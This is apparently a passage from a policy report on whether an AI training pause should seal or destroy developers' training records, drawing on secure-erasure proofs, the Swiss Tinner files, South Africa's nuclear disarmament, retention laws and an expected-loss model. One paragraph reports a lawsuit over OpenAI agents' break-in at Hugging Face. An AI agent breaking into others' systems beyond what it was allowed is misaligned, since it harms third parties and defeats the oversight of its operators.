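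California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data. xAI sued, arguing among other things that the state was taking its trade secrets. A federal court refused to suspend the law while the case continued, and PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that the court found the trade secret claim too abstract. xAI appealed, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) expected a ruling by the end of the year.

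A developer fighting an escrow order would probably have a more concrete claim than one challenging California's publication requirement, because configurations and runbooks are the kind of specific instructions that Hattingh considers easiest to defend as trade secrets. But publication destroys a secret, while under encrypted or key custody the secret would survive and the company would lose only the use of its records for a time. The ban on large training runs would already have removed most of that use, so a court might attribute most of the company's loss to the ban rather than the escrow. Custody that let the custodian read the records would be much harder to defend, particularly if nationals of a rival country worked in the archive.

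Pesticide law offers a model for disclosing safety records while protecting trade secrets. Congress allowed the EPA to disclose health, safety and environmental data but generally protected manufacturing processes, which the agency could reveal only when necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of injury. The Supreme Court left it to Congress to decide how much disclosure the public needed. Legislators could similarly open incident reports and evaluations to approved researchers while keeping training methods encrypted. This would also reduce the number of secrets the government might have to pay for.

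## Destroying records

A developer can hope to get back records that are in a vault or with a custodian, but not records it has erased. Erasure also destroys the incident logs that would help people judge whether training could safely resume. The main reason to consider destruction is that a government that breaks the agreement cannot recover the records either.

### The case for erasing the last copy

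Destroying records goes only one step further than sealing them. Both require a developer to erase its working copies, but destruction also erases the archive that sealing would preserve.

Destroying the archive removes the risk that someone will later break into it, and the expense of cameras and inspectors. Keeping it shut would require the seals, the encryption, the keyholders and the governments behind them to last as long as the pause, and nobody can guarantee that for decades. If the arrangement had, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure over thirty years would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. After a single failure, whoever copied the files would have them for good.

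Files can also be stolen, and a thief who copies encrypted drives today can wait for the encryption to fail.

The third argument for destruction is that surviving records would tempt future leaders to use them. The leaders who sign a pause agreement will probably not be in office fifteen years later, and their successors may face a war, a rumour of a rival's secret project or a company asking for its property back. Opening a vault on their own territory would be quick and fairly cheap, whereas rebuilding a lost recipe would take months, cost money and involve many people who might object. As long as each government has an archive, the other has to plan for the possibility that it will be opened, and may be tempted to open its own first.

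The worked cases based on Gan's model gave some support to destroying records. If others respond to a breach with sanctions or disruption, they have more time to stop a cheat that has really lost its records. All of these arguments assume that the records are actually gone.

### What a witnessed wipe can prove

Inspectors can be very confident that a particular drive is empty. They would first open some of its files and compare them with the developer's cryptographic commitment, since a developer could otherwise wipe a decoy and keep the real drive. After watching software overwrite every block, they would read some blocks back and shred the drive. Shredding matters most for solid-state drives, whose spare cells may still hold old data that ordinary software cannot reach.

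If the archive is encrypted, the parties can also destroy the key. Under the three-of-five arrangement described earlier, any three holders could make the archive unreadable by erasing their shares, because the two remaining shares reveal nothing about the key. This would take minutes, but inspectors could not tell whether a holder had first copied its share, and someone might later find a way to break the encryption. The parties should therefore shred the encrypted drives as well.

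An inspector who watches a wipe must place some trust in the equipment that reports the result. In 2010 the computer scientists Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a method that requires much less trust, called a proof of secure erasure. They designed it for small devices such as sensors, whose owners want to be sure that no malicious code remains. The inspector sends the device as many random numbers as its memory can hold, then asks for them back. The device can answer correctly only if it has stored all of them, which leaves no room for anything else.

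A toy device with eight bits of memory shows why. The inspector sends eight random bits. If the device secretly keeps three bits of an old file, it has room for only five of the new ones and has to guess the other three, which it will do correctly one time in eight. In general,

chance of passing the test while keeping *b* old bits = 1 / 2^*b*

A one-line configuration of 100 characters takes up about 800 bits, so a drive that kept it would have practically no chance of passing. The random numbers contain no pattern, so the drive cannot compress them to make room. Filling a large drive takes many hours, and sending everything back would take about as long. Perito and Tsudik avoid this second transfer by asking for a short code computed from all the numbers, using a key that arrives last. The device cannot compute the code as the data come in and then discard them, because it doesn't yet have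 the key.

The proof works only if inspectors know the drive's true capacity, since a hidden chip could hold the old file. The drive must also be disconnected from any machine that could store the random numbers for it. Inspectors could meet both conditions in a shielded room with equipment they had examined.

Both methods test only one drive, so they would miss a runbook that an engineer had copied to a memory stick the evening before. Inspectors use logs, interviews and inventory checks beforehand to look for other copies.

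If inspectors kept the commitments and the random number added to each record, they could test years later whether a stray file was a copy of a destroyed record, without having kept the record's contents. The test would miss a copy in which even one character had been changed. For the shortest records, such as configurations, keeping the random number would let whoever held it test guesses about what the record contained, so the parties might prefer to erase the number.

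### The Tinner files

Switzerland once tried to destroy every copy of a set of dangerous files under international supervision. In 2004 its investigators seized computers and papers from Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, engineers who had worked for the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan. The files included plans for a nuclear weapon smaller and more sophisticated than the one in drawings found in Libya, according to *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008). The Tinners had also worked for the CIA.

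On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, the Swiss cabinet, used emergency powers in the constitution to secretly order the prosecutors and police to destroy everything they had seized, including all copies, by the end of the year. Officials spent until late December gathering the files from different offices and finished destroying them in February 2008, with the IAEA watching. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, put the total at about 900,000 files, or 500 gigabytes, on more than 80 drives.

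When the Swiss president announced the destruction in May 2008, he said it had kept the documents from terrorists. A diplomat quoted in Crail's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence* doubted this, arguing that a country able to protect billions in numbered bank accounts could "guard a few CDs". The diplomat suspected that the government wanted to remove evidence of the Tinners' work for Western intelligence agencies.

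On 16 December 2008 the prosecutor in charge of the case found 39 binders in the archive of the prosecutor's office. The Swiss parliament's oversight committees, the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010), traced how they got there. In spring 2006 the federal police copied their final report and its attachments for their own use and offered the prosecutor's office a set. Administrative staff accepted without telling the prosecutor, then put the binders in the archive because they were short of space. Nobody needed the binders, and they were forgotten. The prosecutor's office said it did not usually obtain copies this way, but that the arrangement saved it from copying the files itself before passing the case to an investigating magistrate.

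| Where copies survived | Why officials did not destroy them |
|---|---|
| Archive of the prosecutor's office | Staff had forgotten the extra set that the police made for them |
| Two federal courts | The papers had reached the judges through appeals |
| Other governments, foreign advisers and the IAEA | The Swiss order did not apply to them |
| Possibly the Tinners or Khan's other contacts | Nobody knew who else had the digital plans |

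The committees' delegation for intelligence matters thought that a careful review of who had created, passed on, copied and stored the files would have revealed the binders, and it held the project's leader responsible for not carrying one out. Albright and Rietz add that the secrecy of the order made a government-wide search harder. The Swiss government missed 39 binders of paper even though it wanted the files gone, had authority over the offices that held them and had outside experts present. An AI developer destroying records under a pause would have to find copies among thousands of employees and contractors.

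The rediscovery started a dispute that lasted more than four years. In February 2009 the cabinet decided to release most of the binders for the criminal case and asked the IAEA to take the sensitive ones, but the IAEA declined. In June the IAEA advised limiting access to the weapon plans to people who strictly needed them, and said that destroying the documents would be safest once they had served their purpose. The delegation read this as permission to keep the plans until the trial. The cabinet instead decided on 24 June to destroy 103 pages of them at once and replace each page with a description of its contents.

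The Federal Criminal Court objected that the descriptions might not be enough for a proper trial. The delegation argued that a sovereign state should be able to look after fewer than a hundred pages. On 9 July the investigating magistrate searched federal police premises with the help of the Bern cantonal police. The magistrate took a safe believed to hold the keys, but did not get the files. The cabinet eventually agreed to wait.

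In September 2012 the court accepted a plea bargain under which the Tinners served no more time in prison. Ackermann, Bühlmann and Hirter (2025), in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, explain that the judges feared an ordinary trial would end in acquittals or dropped charges because the cabinet had destroyed so much of the evidence. Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files* reports that the justice ministry then destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision, apart from a few documents on uranium enrichment that the IAEA had asked for. By then officials had removed duplicates from the 103 pages, leaving 58. The Swiss Parliament lists the announcement of the destruction under 26 March 2013, more than five years after the original order.

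Swiss officials made two mistakes early in the Tinner affair that would be easy to repeat. They did not separate the weapon plans from the other evidence in time, so they destroyed all of it, including most of the accounts the court later needed to work out how much the Tinners had earned. *Affaire Tinner* (2009), the first report by the Délégation des Commissions de gestion, found that the cabinet also never considered a US proposal to place the plans with a state allowed to possess nuclear weapons, on terms that would have let Swiss prosecutors consult them. The delegation called the destruction disproportionate because the cabinet had not identified any concrete harm to Swiss foreign relations that could be prevented only by interfering so seriously with the courts. It also rejected the cabinet's security grounds, noting that there had been no serious security alarm in the sixteen months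 after the ministry learned of the plans.

### South Africa's shredded documents

South Africa destroyed its nuclear weapons documents before any inspector saw them, but other governments still came to accept that it had disarmed. It had built six weapons and part of a seventh. In February 1990 President F. W. de Klerk ordered them dismantled, and by September 1991 technicians had melted down the highly enriched uranium and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. On 17 March 1993 de Klerk ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents. They finished on 23 March, and he told parliament about the programme the next day.

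South African History Online estimates that the government destroyed 12,000 documents, and reports a later explanation that it wanted to keep any successor government from rebuilding the technology. That explanation is a clear case of the argument from temptation, because the government did not trust its successors with the instructions.

De Klerk then invited the IAEA to check his account. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) shows that what the inspectors could confirm depended on which papers had not been shredded.

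| Question | Records that survived | What inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| Had all the weapons-grade uranium come back? | Transfer and dismantling records | Yes |
| Had the enrichment plant made more than South Africa declared? | Thousands of operating records | The declared amount fitted the plant's capacity |
| Did the remaining parts come from the declared weapons? | Log books of each weapon's construction | Identification numbers matched |
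| How had the first, demonstration device been dismantled? | None | They had only South Africa's account |
| How much natural and depleted uranium had the programme used? | None | No sign that a substantial amount was missing |

The second question was the most worrying. In 1992 the inspectors' estimates of the uranium entering and leaving the plant did not balance, which could have meant that South Africa was hiding material. They made four more visits and went through the plant's old operating records, period by period, until the gap was small enough for normal measurement error to explain. Without those records, South Africa might have faced the same suspicion as Iraq did after its unrecorded destruction.

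Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, concludes that a state should not destroy evidence before anyone has analysed it thoroughly. Kelley was the only nuclear weapons engineer on the IAEA's staff for its visits to South Africa. He writes that the agency was well able to verify the uranium, but that the weapons were especially difficult to verify because most of the records were gone. As far as anyone could determine, South Africa's account of the weapons was true. The IAEA did not formally conclude until 2010 that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use.

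In the late 1990s, the IAEA also mislaid its own files on the day-to-day work in South Africa, and it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008. Most of what the inspectors learned there is now lost. An agency overseeing a pause would need to preserve its own inspection reports while supervising the destruction of other records.

South Africa shredded its weapon documents but kept its uranium accounts. A developer could similarly erase its runbooks but keep a register of which chips ran which jobs, so that inspectors could still check its history. The comparison also supports destruction because instructions for a weapon are of little use without uranium, and instructions for a large training run are of little use without chips. But uranium, unlike a runbook, cannot be copied, so the IAEA could account for the dangerous material even though no inspector had watched the shredding.

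Under the inspectors' working definition, a part was destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if nobody could recognise its function, or if restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than designing or building it again. By the last test, erasing a training recipe would not destroy it during the first years of a pause, because the staff who had used it could rewrite it faster than newcomers could invent it.

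### Laws that require developers to keep records

An order to destroy training records would conflict with laws that require companies to keep some of them. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation and give it to regulators on request. The documentation covers how the developer trained the model, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the data, and the amount of computing used. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks developers to keep superseded versions of this documentation for ten years after a model's release.

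California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer may redact trade secrets from what it publishes but must keep the unredacted text for five years.

These duties mostly cover safety records and general descriptions of training. Neither law appears to require a developer to keep its runbooks or the detailed settings of every experiment, so an agreement could order those destroyed without much legal difficulty. The governments would have to amend their laws before it could cover records that developers must keep.

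Lawsuits are harder to accommodate because nobody can list in advance which files will matter. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Companies in American lawsuits must preserve relevant evidence, and a judge can penalise one that destroys it, for example by telling jurors to assume that the missing files would have hurt its case. The agents' transcripts are obviously relevant. The tasks and scoring programs that shaped the agents' behaviour may be too, but they are also part of the method for training a powerful model.

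If a pause agreement ordered OpenAI to erase such files, the company would have to defy either the agreement or the court. Congress could resolve the conflict, since federal law overrides state law, but the public would reasonably ask whether the company had lobbied for the deletion. The Swiss cabinet's order led to the same suspicion that the CIA had lobbied for it.

Negotiators could postpone destruction for files that a court needs and restrict access to them in the meantime. A possible model is the Swiss rules of June 2009 for the uranium enrichment papers, which let judges, prosecutors, the accused and their lawyers read the papers and make handwritten notes, but not copy them. This would leave a declared copy in existence, so inspectors would have to list it and return when the case ended. Large lawsuits can last ten years, during which the files would have to be as secure as any other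 archive. The Swiss also found that copies held by judges are easy to overlook.

Governments might also have to pay developers a lot of compensation. A developer that has to erase its trade secrets loses the property itself, so its claim would be stronger than under escrow.

### When destruction beats sealing

The choice can be written as a simple comparison of two expected losses. If the parties seal an archive, somebody may break out and use it. If they destroy it, everyone goes without it at an agreed restart. Destruction is better when

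*c* × (1 − *h*) × *s* × *B* > *r* × *V*

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Chance that a party breaks out of the agreement | 0.2 |
| *h* | Chance that this party has an undeclared copy | 0.5 |
| *s* | Chance that it could open its sealed archive and use it before others responded | 0.5 |
| *B* | Harm done by the speed it would gain from the records | 100 |
| *r* | Chance of an agreed restart | 0.6 |
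| *V* | Value of the records at that restart | 5 |

The left side is the harm that destruction prevents. It includes 1 − *h* because erasing the archive makes no difference to a cheat that has another copy. With these numbers, the harm prevented is 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 and the expected loss at the restart is 0.6 × 5 = 3, so destruction is better. If *h*, the chance of an undeclared copy, is 0.8, the harm prevented falls to 2 and sealing is better. The two sides are equal at *h* = 0.7.

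These values are made up for illustration, and nobody has a sound estimate of any of them. The comparison still helps show which assumptions matter. The next table changes one assumption of the first example at a time, except in the last row, which changes both *B* and *V* to represent a different kind of record.

| Change | Harm prevented | Value lost | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 3 | Destroy |
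| An undeclared copy is likelier (*h* = 0.8) | 2 | 3 | Seal |
| Inspectors hold a second key abroad (*s* = 0.1) | 1 | 3 | Seal |
| An agreed restart is unlikely (*r* = 0.2) | 5 | 1 | Destroy |
| The files are incident logs (*B* = 10, *V* = 20) | 0.5 | 12 | Seal |

Giving inspectors a second key removes most of the danger that destroying the records is meant to remove, without hindering a lawful restart. Anyone arguing for destruction therefore has to show that the available locks are poor. The case for destruction is strongest if inspectors cannot hold a key or if nobody expects the pause to end.

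*h* is the chance that a government which breaks out has an undeclared copy. It is probably higher than the behaviour of the average developer suggests, because a government that plans to break out is more likely than others to have kept a copy. Negotiators who underestimated *h* would overestimate what destruction achieves.

The formula also leaves out the delay the honest party would face if it responded to a breach by resuming its own training without its erased records. The delay would do the most harm if the cheat had kept a copy. If it did 30 units of harm, the expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3. The total loss from destruction would then rise to 6, against 5 units of harm prevented, so sealing rather than destruction would be the better choice in the first example. This extra loss disappears if governments intend to respond only with sanctions.

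So far *h* has been the same under both options, but an order to destroy may itself raise it. A company that expects its archive back has a modest reason to hide a spare copy. A company about to lose its most valuable know-how for good has a much stronger one, and its government may quietly agree. Writing *h₁* for the chance of an undeclared copy under sealing and *h₂* for the chance under destruction, the comparison becomes

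*c* × *B* × [*h₁* + (1 − *h₁*) × *s* − *h₂*] > *r* × *V*

The first two terms in the brackets add up to the chance that a cheat can use the records under sealing, either from a hidden copy or from the archive. If *h₁* is 0.5, that chance is 0.75. Suppose an order to destroy the records raises the chance of a hidden copy from 0.5 to 0.6. The left side is then 0.2 × 100 × 0.15 = 3, which equals the value lost, so an increase of ten percentage points would cancel destruction's whole advantage. If the chance of a hidden copy rose above 0.75, a cheat would be more likely to have usable records after an order to destroy them than under sealing.
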